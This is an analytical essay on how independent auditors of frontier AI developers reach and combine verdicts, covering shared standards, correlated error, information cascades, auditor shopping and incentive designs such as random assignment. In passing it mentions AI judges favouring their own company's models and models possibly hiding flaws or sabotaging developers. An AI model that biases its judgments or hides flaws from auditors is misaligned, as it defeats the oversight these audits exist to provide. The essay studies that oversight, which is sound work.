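| Test guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Operating standard | No | Yes | Automated tests only | Too new to tell | Government institutes wrote it |
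| Anthropic's threshold for faster research | Pass criterion | Not quite | Yes | One risk at one company | Updated in August 2026 | Anthropic decides |

All six shared candidates are operating standards, so the hypothesis that most standards specify how to audit and few specify what counts as failing holds for this group. They do well on publicity and fairly well on generality, but none yields a single verdict on a developer, which is what customers need most. AEF-1, for example, sets rules for auditors, so a developer whose model helps people make weapons does not violate it.

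Few of those who might have to act on a verdict, such as hospitals, pension funds and public purchasers, helped write these texts. Participants can also contribute tasks without deciding what counts as harm or how to score it. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three joint testing exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the researchers found no record of it running a model.

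Two drafts come closer to a pass criterion. One, from the engineering association IEEE, provides criteria and scoring for the trustworthiness of AI systems, including their safety, transparency, privacy and fairness. An IEEE working group approved the draft in April 2026. To turn the scores into a pass or a fail, an auditor would need a cut-off and a rule for models that score well on privacy but badly on safety.

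The other draft comes from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum. It has published version 1.0 of a framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. These tests make this the most promising of the drafts for anyone who wants auditors to agree. However, the framework covers only jailbreaks, and customers still wouldn't know which ratings are unacceptable. They may also hesitate to adopt a scale that the companies under audit wrote, even if it proves reliable.

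Auditors had good reasons to standardise their methods first. They can agree that a week is too short for a difficult test without agreeing on how much biological risk is tolerable, and nobody has authorised a group of small non-profits to decide that for everyone else. The measurements may also be too poor to support a precise limit. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, called the situation "a mess" and told NPR that results become less certain as testers move from single models to systems of several agents.

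### Developers' own thresholds

Without a shared pass criterion, auditors often use the developer's own. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, and Anthropic's models against Anthropic's threshold for faster research. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors assess a company against its own safety policies, as well as regulations and industry best practice.

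Judging a developer against its own promises helps its auditors by giving them a common question, but it doesn't make verdicts comparable across developers. Suppose two companies' models both raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. Company X has promised to stop at 20% and company Y at 30%. Every competent auditor would find X over its limit and Y within its own, although the models are equally dangerous. If customers punished companies for exceeding their limits, X would lose business to Y and learn to set a higher limit next time.

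A company can also change its own threshold, and sometimes it should, because early thresholds may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But customers need a stable rule before they join a costly boycott, and a rule that the developer can rewrite alone is not stable enough.

Customers could instead rely on the rule that every developer must do what it promised, even though promises differ between companies. Auditors should find it fairly easy to agree on whether a company that crossed its threshold then took the steps it had announced. None of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to check this. The rule rewards vagueness, because a company that promises only to "consider" halting training will almost never break its word. Auditors would therefore also have to report which promises were too vague to test.

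Even without a common threshold, auditors could reduce the problem by judging each model against every major developer's limits. In the example, they would report that both models exceed X's limit and neither exceeds Y's. Customers could then see that the models are equally dangerous and that the companies differ only in what they promised. The auditor would need comparable data from both companies, which can be hard to get. For instance, METR's main measure of Anthropic's progress is Anthropic's own version of a public index. Customers would also have to agree on one limit before they could act on it together.

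## When other auditors follow a leading one

Customers cannot learn from any of the shared standards whether a developer has failed, but an auditor can tell them. They could therefore coordinate by all acting on one auditor's conclusions instead of relying on a shared standard. Other auditors might also follow that auditor, by copying its methods or hesitating to contradict it. Customers would then have one verdict to act on, but the other auditors' agreement would be weaker evidence that the verdict was right.

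### METR and AISI as leaders

METR is currently the most likely leader. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) and Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* call its time horizon a reference for measuring what AI agents can do. The widely read AI 2027 forecast extrapolates the same measure. The passage of Amodei's essay that proposes embedded evaluators, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), gives METR as its only example. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and by early 2024 the British government had worked with it on safety testing, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

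AISI has government funding and backing, so other governments may prefer to follow it. Its work on safeguards against cyberattacks is also well known, but METR does a wider range of work. The two are partners, so an AISI report that agreed with METR's might not be fully independent. This evidence of prominence is anecdotal, and a count of citations might give a different result.

Citing an auditor is also different from following it. A journalist who prints METR's figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is citing METR. A developer follows METR only if METR's work changes what the developer does, and another auditor follows METR only if METR's verdict changes its own. There is some evidence that developers respond to METR. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's testing of its open-weight gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's follow-up. But OpenAI also gave METR a narrower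 embedded assessment than METR had proposed. Other auditors have had few chances to follow METR's verdicts because they seldom answer the same questions.

### The case for a leader

A leading auditor can act quickly. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in August, the month after it happened. A standards committee would probably still have been discussing definitions then. There was no existing text on how to classify such an attack, so the investigators had to decide which facts mattered. An experienced auditor can do that without waiting for a rule.

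A leading auditor also makes it easier to start a boycott. In Hadfield and Weingast's worked example, the first buyer to boycott needs the common logic to match at least 0.47/p of its grievances, where p is the probability that the other buyer will join. If the buyers rely on different auditors, and the second auditor condemns the conduct only 70% of the time, then p is at most 0.7 and the first buyer needs a match of at least 67%. If both buyers rely on the same auditor, p could approach 1, and a match of about 47% would be enough. Customers may therefore do better with a leading auditor they often disagree with than with separate auditors who suit each of them better.

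### How far shareholders follow a proxy adviser

Investment funds vote on directors, mergers and executive pay at thousands of companies, and most buy recommendations from proxy advisers instead of studying each vote. Shu explains in *The proxy advisory industry* that all but the largest investors are reluctant to spend money on monitoring the companies they own, while an adviser can research a company once and sell the result to many clients. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest adviser, has more than 1,600 institutional clients.

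ISS's influence is hard to measure because ISS and shareholders may independently dislike the same pay package. Malenko and Shen (2018) used an arbitrary ISS cutoff to separate influence from independent agreement. They studied "say-on-pay" votes, in which shareholders give a non-binding opinion on executive pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay practices in depth only if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were below the median for its industry.

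A company just below the median is much like one just above it, except that ISS looks at it more closely. The probability of a negative recommendation was about 25% just below the median and 10% just above it. Voting support was also lower just below the median. To estimate the effect of the recommendation itself, Malenko and Shen divided this difference in support by 0.15, the difference between the two probabilities. They found that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points, which implies that support was about 4 points lower just below the median.

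That is a large effect, since companies often change their pay practices when more than 20% of votes go against them. Earlier estimates ranged from 5.7 to 25 points. Malenko and Shen found no drop in 2012, when ISS no longer used the rule, or in votes the rule had never covered. The effect was stronger at companies with many small or short-term institutional investors, who have less reason to do their own research. Malenko (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, cautions that the design can't directly establish the effect on other kinds of vote, in later years, or at companies far from the cut-off.

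So one organisation's opinion can influence many separate decisions at once, even when nobody has to follow it. The effect would probably be smaller for an AI auditor. A fund loses almost nothing by voting against a pay package, but a hospital that leaves a developer may lose a useful product. ISS also tells its clients how to vote, while METR doesn't tell customers what to buy. And the 25 points don't show why the funds followed ISS. They may have trusted its research or expected other funds to follow it.

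Malenko and Shen did not judge whether this influence was good. ISS and Glass Lewis together have over 90% of the market, and *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) finds that their recommendations appear to favour what socially responsible investors want, although these are a fairly small share of all investors. *Proxy advisers have inherent incentive to create controversy, study shows* (2022) describes research by Nadya and Andrey Malenko which found that advisers also have an incentive to recommend voting against management. A leader's verdicts may therefore partly reflect what is good for its business, though this doesn't mean the advice is misleading. Likewise, an AI auditor might gain from alarming findings if it depends on attention from donors, or from reassuring ones if it depends on developers for access.

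### How many auditors are really judging

Correlated error is the tendency of auditors to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose n auditors estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one auditor's error. If the errors were independent, it would be 1/n times. The group is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent auditors:

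effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Auditors | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, four auditors are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of auditors is worth more than two. Hiring six more auditors of the same kind would be expensive and would raise the total only from 1.6 to about 1.8.

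The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, but correlation also matters for pass-or-fail verdicts. If two auditors are each right 80% of the time, increasing the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5 would raise their agreement from 68% to 84% of claims without making either auditor more accurate.

The difference is greatest in how often all the auditors are wrong. Four such auditors judging independently would all be wrong on 0.16% of claims. Suppose instead that they share one source of error and reach the same verdict on half of all claims, and judge independently on the other half. The correlation is then 0.5, and all four are wrong on about 10% of claims, 63 times as often.

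### Cascades

Auditors can also make the same mistake because each learns from earlier auditors. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and later ones reasonably ignore their own evidence because the earlier decisions seem to outweigh it. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992.

Suppose auditors publish their verdicts one after another. Each auditor's private test gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the tests behind them. If the first two auditors pass a model, the third should pass it even if the model fails the third's own test, because two favourable results outweigh one unfavourable result. The fourth learns nothing from the third's verdict, since the third would have passed the model either way. The fourth therefore passes it too, and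 if later auditors do the same, twenty might approve the model based on only two tests.

The first two auditors will both be wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, the process starts again with the next pair, assuming each auditor trusts its own test in a tie. A long line of auditors will therefore settle on the wrong verdict about 16% of the time (9/58), and adding more auditors won't reduce that. If they had all reported separately, the majority verdict would be wrong about 10% of the time with nine auditors and less than 2% of the time with 25.

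In a cascade, every auditor is trying to be right and none is afraid to disagree, but their verdicts leave out most of the evidence behind them. If the first two auditors had also published their test results, later auditors could have combined those results with their own, and every test would have informed the later verdicts. METR and other auditors do publish many of their measurements, which makes a pure cascade less likely. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of research speed, so another auditor could rely on little more than METR's conclusion.

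### A public estimate that everyone sees

Auditors may also give a leader's estimate too much weight because they want to agree with each other. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied this motive in a general model with central banks and financial markets in mind. If the model is applied to auditing, each follower has a private estimate of some quantity, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research, and everyone sees the leader's estimate. Each follower wants to be close to the truth, but also close to what the others report, perhaps because an outlier looks incompetent.

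Let w be the importance of matching the others, from 0 to 1. Let a be the precision of the leader's estimate and b the precision of each private one, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. The errors are all independent. Each follower then gives the leader's estimate a weight of

a / (a + (1 − w)b)

and gives its own estimate the rest. If the leader and followers are equally precise and w is 0.5, the leader's estimate gets two thirds of the weight. If the followers cared only about the truth, it would get half. The leader's estimate has this extra pull because it helps a follower predict what the others will report, as they have all seen it too.

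Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close people's actions are to the truth. They leave out the benefit of matching others because in their model one person's gain from it is another's loss. If every estimate has an error variance of 1, the ideal equal weighting gives an average squared error of 0.50. Followers who overreact to the leader by giving it two thirds of their weight have an average squared error of 0.56, which is still much lower than the 1.00 they would have without a leader.

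A slightly better leader makes followers less accurate only when

a/b < (2w − 1)(1 − w)

This can happen only if w is above 0.5, meaning that matching matters more than being right. The table shows what happens when w is 0.75 and each private estimate has a precision of 1.

| Leader's precision | Weight on the leader | Most accurate weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
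| 0.05 | 17% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

Many readers took Morris and Shin's result as an argument against publishing information. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model mostly supports publication. The right-hand side of the condition is never more than 1/8, so making the public estimate more precise does harm only if its error variance is over eight times that of a private one. He also showed that people are better off with a public estimate than without one whenever it is at least as precise as their own. METR has had better access to Anthropic than most auditors, so its estimates are unlikely to have eight times the error variance of theirs. In the original model, METR's publications should therefore make other auditors more accurate.

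*Social Value of Public Information*, by Morris, Shin and Tong, accepts Svensson's conclusions but points out that they assume independent errors. In its example, two followers' private estimates share part of their error. The leader has two equally precise sources, one with the same shared error and one without it. If the leader publishes the average of the two, the followers' average squared error is 0.39 when w is 0.5. If it publishes only the source without the shared error, which is half as precise as the average, the followers' average squared error falls to 0.35. A leader with a less precise but different test can therefore be more useful than one with a better version of the test everyone else uses.

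Whether publishing the average is better depends on how much shared error the leader's first source contains. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume half as much shared error, and then publishing the average is clearly better (0.20 against 0.35). Nobody has measured how much error METR shares with other auditors, so we don't know which example is closer to its situation.

Following a leading auditor can make each follower's estimate more accurate but the average of all the auditors' estimates much less accurate. Suppose a leader and four followers each start with an equally good, independent estimate, and the followers then put two thirds of their weight on the leader's. If an insurer averages the five published figures, the error variance will be 0.56 times a single auditor's, equivalent to averaging only 1.8 independent estimates. If the followers had published their original estimates,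 it would have been 0.20 times, equivalent to averaging five. The insurer could recover those estimates if it knew how much weight each follower had given the leader's, but audit reports don't usually disclose this.

Auditors that follow another may also do less work. Morris and Shin note that private information loses value when people give it little weight, so they have less reason to gather it. An auditor that expects its verdict to be close to METR's might run fewer tests of its own.

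The model's measure of welfare fits auditors better than it fits customers. Matching is valuable in itself for customers, because acting together may deter a developer, whereas auditors who match each other merely to avoid embarrassment create nothing of value. However, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* that when people gain from matching each other, they become more sensitive to public information and their combined behaviour becomes more volatile. For example, if METR wrongly failed a developer, the customers who followed METR would all leave at once.

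### What AI auditors share

Auditors can make the same mistakes without following a leader, because they may share funders, staff, software and ideas. METR relies mainly on donations, and in August 2026 it announced it had raised $71 million in six months. Xataka lists donors such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and three groups close to effective altruism: Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into research on catastrophic risks from AI.

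In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this is typical of the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded charities that then set up those companies' evaluators.

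The auditors also have close ties to the companies. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

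Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, goes further, claiming that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund the foundations that support METR. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not check it. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

METR responds that it takes no money from frontier developers or their employees. Its donation page also excludes gifts made at those employees' direction. As worded, this wouldn't exclude an investor who owns shares in a developer but doesn't work there. METR's spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. The test in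 METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole network of funders and evaluators, and suggests that the network fails it.

These criticisms imply opposite biases, since ties to Anthropic could make METR too lenient and ties to a movement worried about catastrophe could make it too alarmed. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports but also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. That record doesn't clearly support either criticism, but it doesn't rule out bias.

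Whether several auditors share a bias matters more for correlated error than the direction of the bias. A common donor could influence which risks get funding without ever commenting on a finding, so all its grantees could overlook the same danger. Researchers who trained together may also consider the same tests obvious, which would be a problem even if they were all honest. Shared software adds to the risk. METR and Apollo Research have both adopted Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, and a fault in it could affect all three organisations' results, though many users are more likely to notice one.

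### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Auditors increasingly use AI models to read long records and mark answers, so errors by these AI judges become errors in the audits. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four such judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. He took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had a model from each company reply. A safe reply would acknowledge the gap, hedge or ask a question rather than answer confidently. Each judge marked all 200 replies, except for two that one judge's filters blocked.

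The judges agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.65). Two independent clinicians separately marked a sample of 50 replies without seeing which model had written each one or how the judges had marked it. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the sample, while the judges approved between 66% and 84%. Of the 31 replies that all four judges approved, this clinician approved only 74%.

Afrasyab's figures allow a rough check of whether the judges' errors were independent. The stricter clinician rejected 24 replies, of which the judges individually approved 17, 16, 12 and 9. If their errors had been independent, we would expect about two of the 24 to be approved by all four judges, but eight were. Part of the difference may be because some replies were harder to judge than others, which is one way errors become correlated.

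The clinicians disagreed too (kappa = 0.47), and the more lenient one accepted 84% of the replies the judges had unanimously approved. The sample is small, and truncating a message sometimes left a question the model could still answer. So the exact figures may not apply to other tasks, and certainly not to sabotage or cyberattacks.

Judges also tended to favour models from their own company. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers as too confident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them that way. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Afrasyab still found that judges from the four companies tended overall to favour their own company's models, though the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. An auditor that used a developer's model to judge that developer's other models could introduce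 this bias into its verdicts even if it had no financial tie to the company.

Adding judges didn't reliably improve agreement with the stricter clinician. The best single judge had a kappa of 0.55. The four-judge panel had a kappa of 0.30 when two votes were enough to approve a reply, and 0.56 when approval had to be unanimous. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the rules, but they are a reason not to count similar judges as separate votes.

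### Keeping verdicts separate

To keep the advantages of a leader without letting followers rely on its verdict, auditors could each give a sealed verdict to a third party before any of them published or discussed the case, much as Afrasyab's clinicians marked replies without seeing anyone else's marks. Followers could still revise their verdicts after reading the leader's, as long as they published both versions. Sealing verdicts takes longer, so an auditor that found an urgent danger should be free to report it immediately. It also doesn't help with mistakes that come from shared tests or training.

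Auditors could also publish dissent within their own teams. METR disclosed that its staff were not unanimous about whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. It could also publish each person's estimate, but a developer might then quote only the most favourable one. Courts deal with a similar problem by issuing one binding judgment with the dissents attached, so people can act on a single answer and still see how contested it was.

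Varied methods reduce correlated error directly. Suppose a developer already has one good auditor. Adding an equally good auditor whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's would raise the effective number of auditors to 1.33. Adding a worse auditor, with twice the error variance but independent errors, would raise it to 1.5, provided that readers gave the worse auditor half as much weight. It can therefore make sense to hire a less accomplished auditor with a different background. Anthropic is using METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports early discussions with Hugging Face. These organisations have quite different backgrounds, but their errors can offset each other only where they examine the same question.

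Disagreements are harder to interpret when auditors use different methods, so auditors would need common rules for reporting which model version they tested, what access they had and how they scored the results. AEF-1 already covers some of this. The rules should not require all auditors to use the same test, because that would bring back the shared errors.

Auditors could estimate r. A developer could plant 100 known flaws in a set of test systems and give them to two auditors separately. If each auditor missed 20 flaws and their errors were independent, they would miss about four of the same flaws. If they missed 12 of the same flaws, the correlation would be 0.5. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if a model is hiding them, so the true correlation could be higher.

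## Who chooses the auditor and how verdicts are combined

When several auditors judge a developer separately, their verdicts will sometimes conflict. Customers, insurers and governments then need a rule for combining the verdicts, and the choice of rule can matter more than the quality of any one auditor.

Suppose four auditors judge whether a developer is safe, and each independently has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe one. If one pass is enough, an unsafe developer is approved 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Requiring all four to pass it reduces that to 0.01% (0.1⁴).

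The strict rule, under which one failure is enough to block a release, can block safe developers. If each auditor also wrongly fails a safe developer 10% of the time, the rule blocks 34% of safe developers. The table compares all four rules. Its last two columns assume that the auditors share a source of error and give the same verdict half the time, which makes the correlation between their errors 0.5.

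| Passes required | Unsafe let through, independent errors | Safe blocked, independent errors | Unsafe let through, correlated errors | Safe blocked, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 22% | 5.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 0.4% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.01% | 34% | 5.0% | 22% |

If auditors' errors are independent, requiring four passes instead of three stops another 0.36% of unsafe developers and blocks another 29% of safe ones. If safe and unsafe developers are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if letting an unsafe developer through does more than 81 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one developer in ten is unsafe, that threshold rises to 729 times. The stricter rule might be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not for one that sometimes gives bad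 legal advice.

Correlated errors make the rules' results more alike. Because the auditors often make the same mistakes, unanimity now lets through 5% of unsafe developers, 500 times as many as before, and blocks fewer safe ones. If the auditors always agreed, every rule would let through 10% of unsafe developers and block 10% of safe ones, because the combined verdict would always match each auditor's own.

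These figures assume that all four auditors answer the same question. If each covers a different risk, as OpenAI's four embedded assessors do, a majority vote makes no sense, because a model that is safe in three respects can still be dangerous in the fourth. The developer should have to pass all four audits, but this protects the public much less than four verdicts on one question. A developer that is unsafe in one respect passes 7.3% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³), when the relevant auditor misses the problem and the other three correctly pass it. The rule still blocks 34% of developers that are safe in every respect.

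A cheaper arrangement is to hire two auditors and call in a third only if they disagree. If the auditors' errors are independent, this lets through 2.8% of unsafe developers, blocks 2.8% of safe ones, and needs the third auditor only 18% of the time. But if the developer could choose a third auditor certain to pass it, 19% of unsafe developers would get through.

Without a central enforcer, anyone who might sanction a developer can use their own rule for combining verdicts. An insurer might refuse cover after a single failure, while a customer who likes the product might treat a single pass as enough. Customers who want to punish a developer together therefore need to agree on both a pass criterion and how to treat mixed verdicts.

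### Auditor shopping

Auditor shopping means choosing the auditor expected to be most lenient. A developer could also hire auditors one after another and publish only the favourable verdict, so that one pass would be enough whatever the rule for combining verdicts. If ten equally strict, honest auditors each independently have a 10% chance of passing an unsafe developer, at least one will pass it 65% of the time. With the correlated errors in the table, that falls to 38%. Shared methods therefore make a panel of auditors less useful, but they also reduce an unsafe developer's chance of finding an auditor that will pass it.

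Disclosing every verdict removes most of the advantage. In the example with four independent auditors, one pass and three failures are 81 times as likely for an unsafe developer as for a safe one, so customers who saw all four verdicts would not find the pass reassuring. Requiring developers to announce each audit before it starts would make failures hard to hide.

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that issuers' shopping for the best rating can bias published credit ratings even if every agency is honest. They argued that the problem is worse for complicated assets, because agencies' opinions of them vary more and issuers gain more from shopping. Frontier AI models are complicated too, and even one auditor's estimates for a single model can vary widely.

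Auditors can also lower their standards to keep clients. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* uses this to explain the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

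The downgrades alone don't prove that the agencies were trying to please banks, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. A study by John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang (2013) is more revealing. It found that collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of other debts, defaulted more often when they had AAA ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's than when they had only one. If banks had been picking the more generous of two honest opinions, we would expect the securities with a single rating to do worse, because the other agency had presumably been less generous. The study suggests that agencies instead loosened their judgments to match their competitors', so a second AAA rating falsely reassured investors.

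There is less evidence about AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, as saying that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". This is one politician's account of private conversations, but it points to evaluators' dependence on developers for access, which changing who pays would not solve. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and still depends on developers in this way.

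### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether reforms can work comes from a trial with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there had to get an environmental audit, and they normally chose and paid the auditor themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system, while for the rest the researchers changed several things at once:

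- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

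Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Better incentives thus improved the work of existing auditors, without replacing them with more honest ones. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

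Back-checking is also harder in AI, because nobody can easily check a verdict that a model will not sabotage its developer, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again. A government could back-check narrower findings, such as whether a known attack gets past a safeguard, or plant flaws in test systems and see which auditors find them. The factories also had reason to worry about accurate reports, because Gujarat's environmental regulator could punish polluters and even close them down. An honest report about an AI developer will have less effect if nobody is prepared to act on it.

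Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can all do the job, and frontier AI may not have one. An auditor who specialises in biological weapons shouldn't be assigned to check a company's computer security. A government could draw at random from the qualified auditors in each speciality, though some specialities might have only two or three.

### A market of licensed auditors

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) summarises the idea, governments would set targets and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one of them to show that they meet the targets. The regulators could have powers such as imposing fines. They would compete for clients, and Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would produce better tests than a government could write.

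Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a similar plan, in which the licensed auditors are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that the government would decide what counts as safe enough, and the IVOs would use their own methods to test whether a system meets that standard. Companies that took part would get a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Because the government would set the standard, auditors could use different tests without each deciding how much risk was acceptable.

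The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed protecting certified companies from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*. This protection would make a certificate much more valuable than one that offers only legal certainty, so developers would be more tempted to shop for a lenient auditor. It would also remove a possible sanction, because victims may not be able to sue a company that persuaded such an auditor to certify it.

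Scholl argues that such a market would reward auditors for being quick, cheap and lenient. An auditor that did more than the government's minimum would lose clients to one that did not. People buying a building usually want strict inspections because they could be inside if it catches fire. The buyers of an AI model, however, may not bear the harm it does to others. They might even see a lenient auditor as a sign that the developer cares about useful features.

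Scholl also doubts that punishment would keep auditors honest. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after auditing the fraudulent energy company Enron, but governments have since been reluctant to destroy a large accounting firm because so few remain. They would be just as reluctant to destroy an AI auditor if only three or four licensed auditors could do the work.

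Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but Scholl objects that it would also end the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That is a serious problem for the original proposal, but auditors can compete on accuracy rather than for the developer's favour. In Gujarat, the researchers randomly assigned auditors and still rewarded accuracy. A government could similarly assign more work to AI auditors who found more planted flaws, and less to those who raised more false alarms.

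Fathom thinks a competitive market suits voluntary audits of ordinary harms better than mandatory audits of catastrophic risks. It supports mandatory audits for catastrophic risks but leaves open whether one auditor or many should do them. Having a single auditor would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but no other auditor would be there to catch its mistakes.

### Incentives for vigilant auditors

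Bova and colleagues examined how governments should pay licensed auditors. In their model, an auditor can invest in good tests, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or save money and catch none. Good tests leave the auditor one unit worse off. Companies see whether the auditor has invested and then decide how careful to be. The interesting case is when companies are careful only if the auditor has good tests.

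If the government pays auditors a bounty of, say, 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, companies still end up unsafe. When an auditor invests, companies behave safely, so it catches none and loses 1. An auditor that doesn't invest loses nothing, so auditors learn not to invest, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Alternatively, the government could pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any auditor that misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this a "vigilant incentive". An auditor with good tests deters unsafe behaviour, keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2. An auditor with poor tests fails to catch its unsafe clients and ends up with nothing. In the simulations, many but not all auditors learned to invest in good tests, and some companies were still unsafe.

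Larger payments and better detection may also discourage companies from taking risks that would benefit society. In one set of simulations, a detection rate of about 60% came closest to making companies careful only when society would want them to be.

The scheme depends on the government discovering what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it does, but suppose it discovers a missed failure only with probability s. If the payment is g and good tests cost 1, an auditor with good tests ends up with g − 1, while one with poor tests keeps (1 − s)g on average. Investing in good tests therefore pays only if s × g is more than 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of missed failures. If it discovered only 20%, it would have to pay more than 5. A hidden danger that never causes an accident might go undiscovered for years, so the payment might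 have to be very large.

The model also matches each company with an auditor, so it doesn't account for companies shopping for one. If companies could choose, those that wanted to cut corners would look for an auditor with poor tests. Incentives for vigilance are therefore more promising when combined with random assignment than when used instead of it.

### Insurers as auditors

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better reason to be careful than an auditor who collects the same fee either way. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* therefore recommends mandatory liability insurance instead of auditors chosen by developers. Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance programme that would require developers to pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, with independent experts helping to model the risks. Trout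 recommends basing the fee on the run's effective computing power. This is easy to apply, but if computing power were the only factor, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

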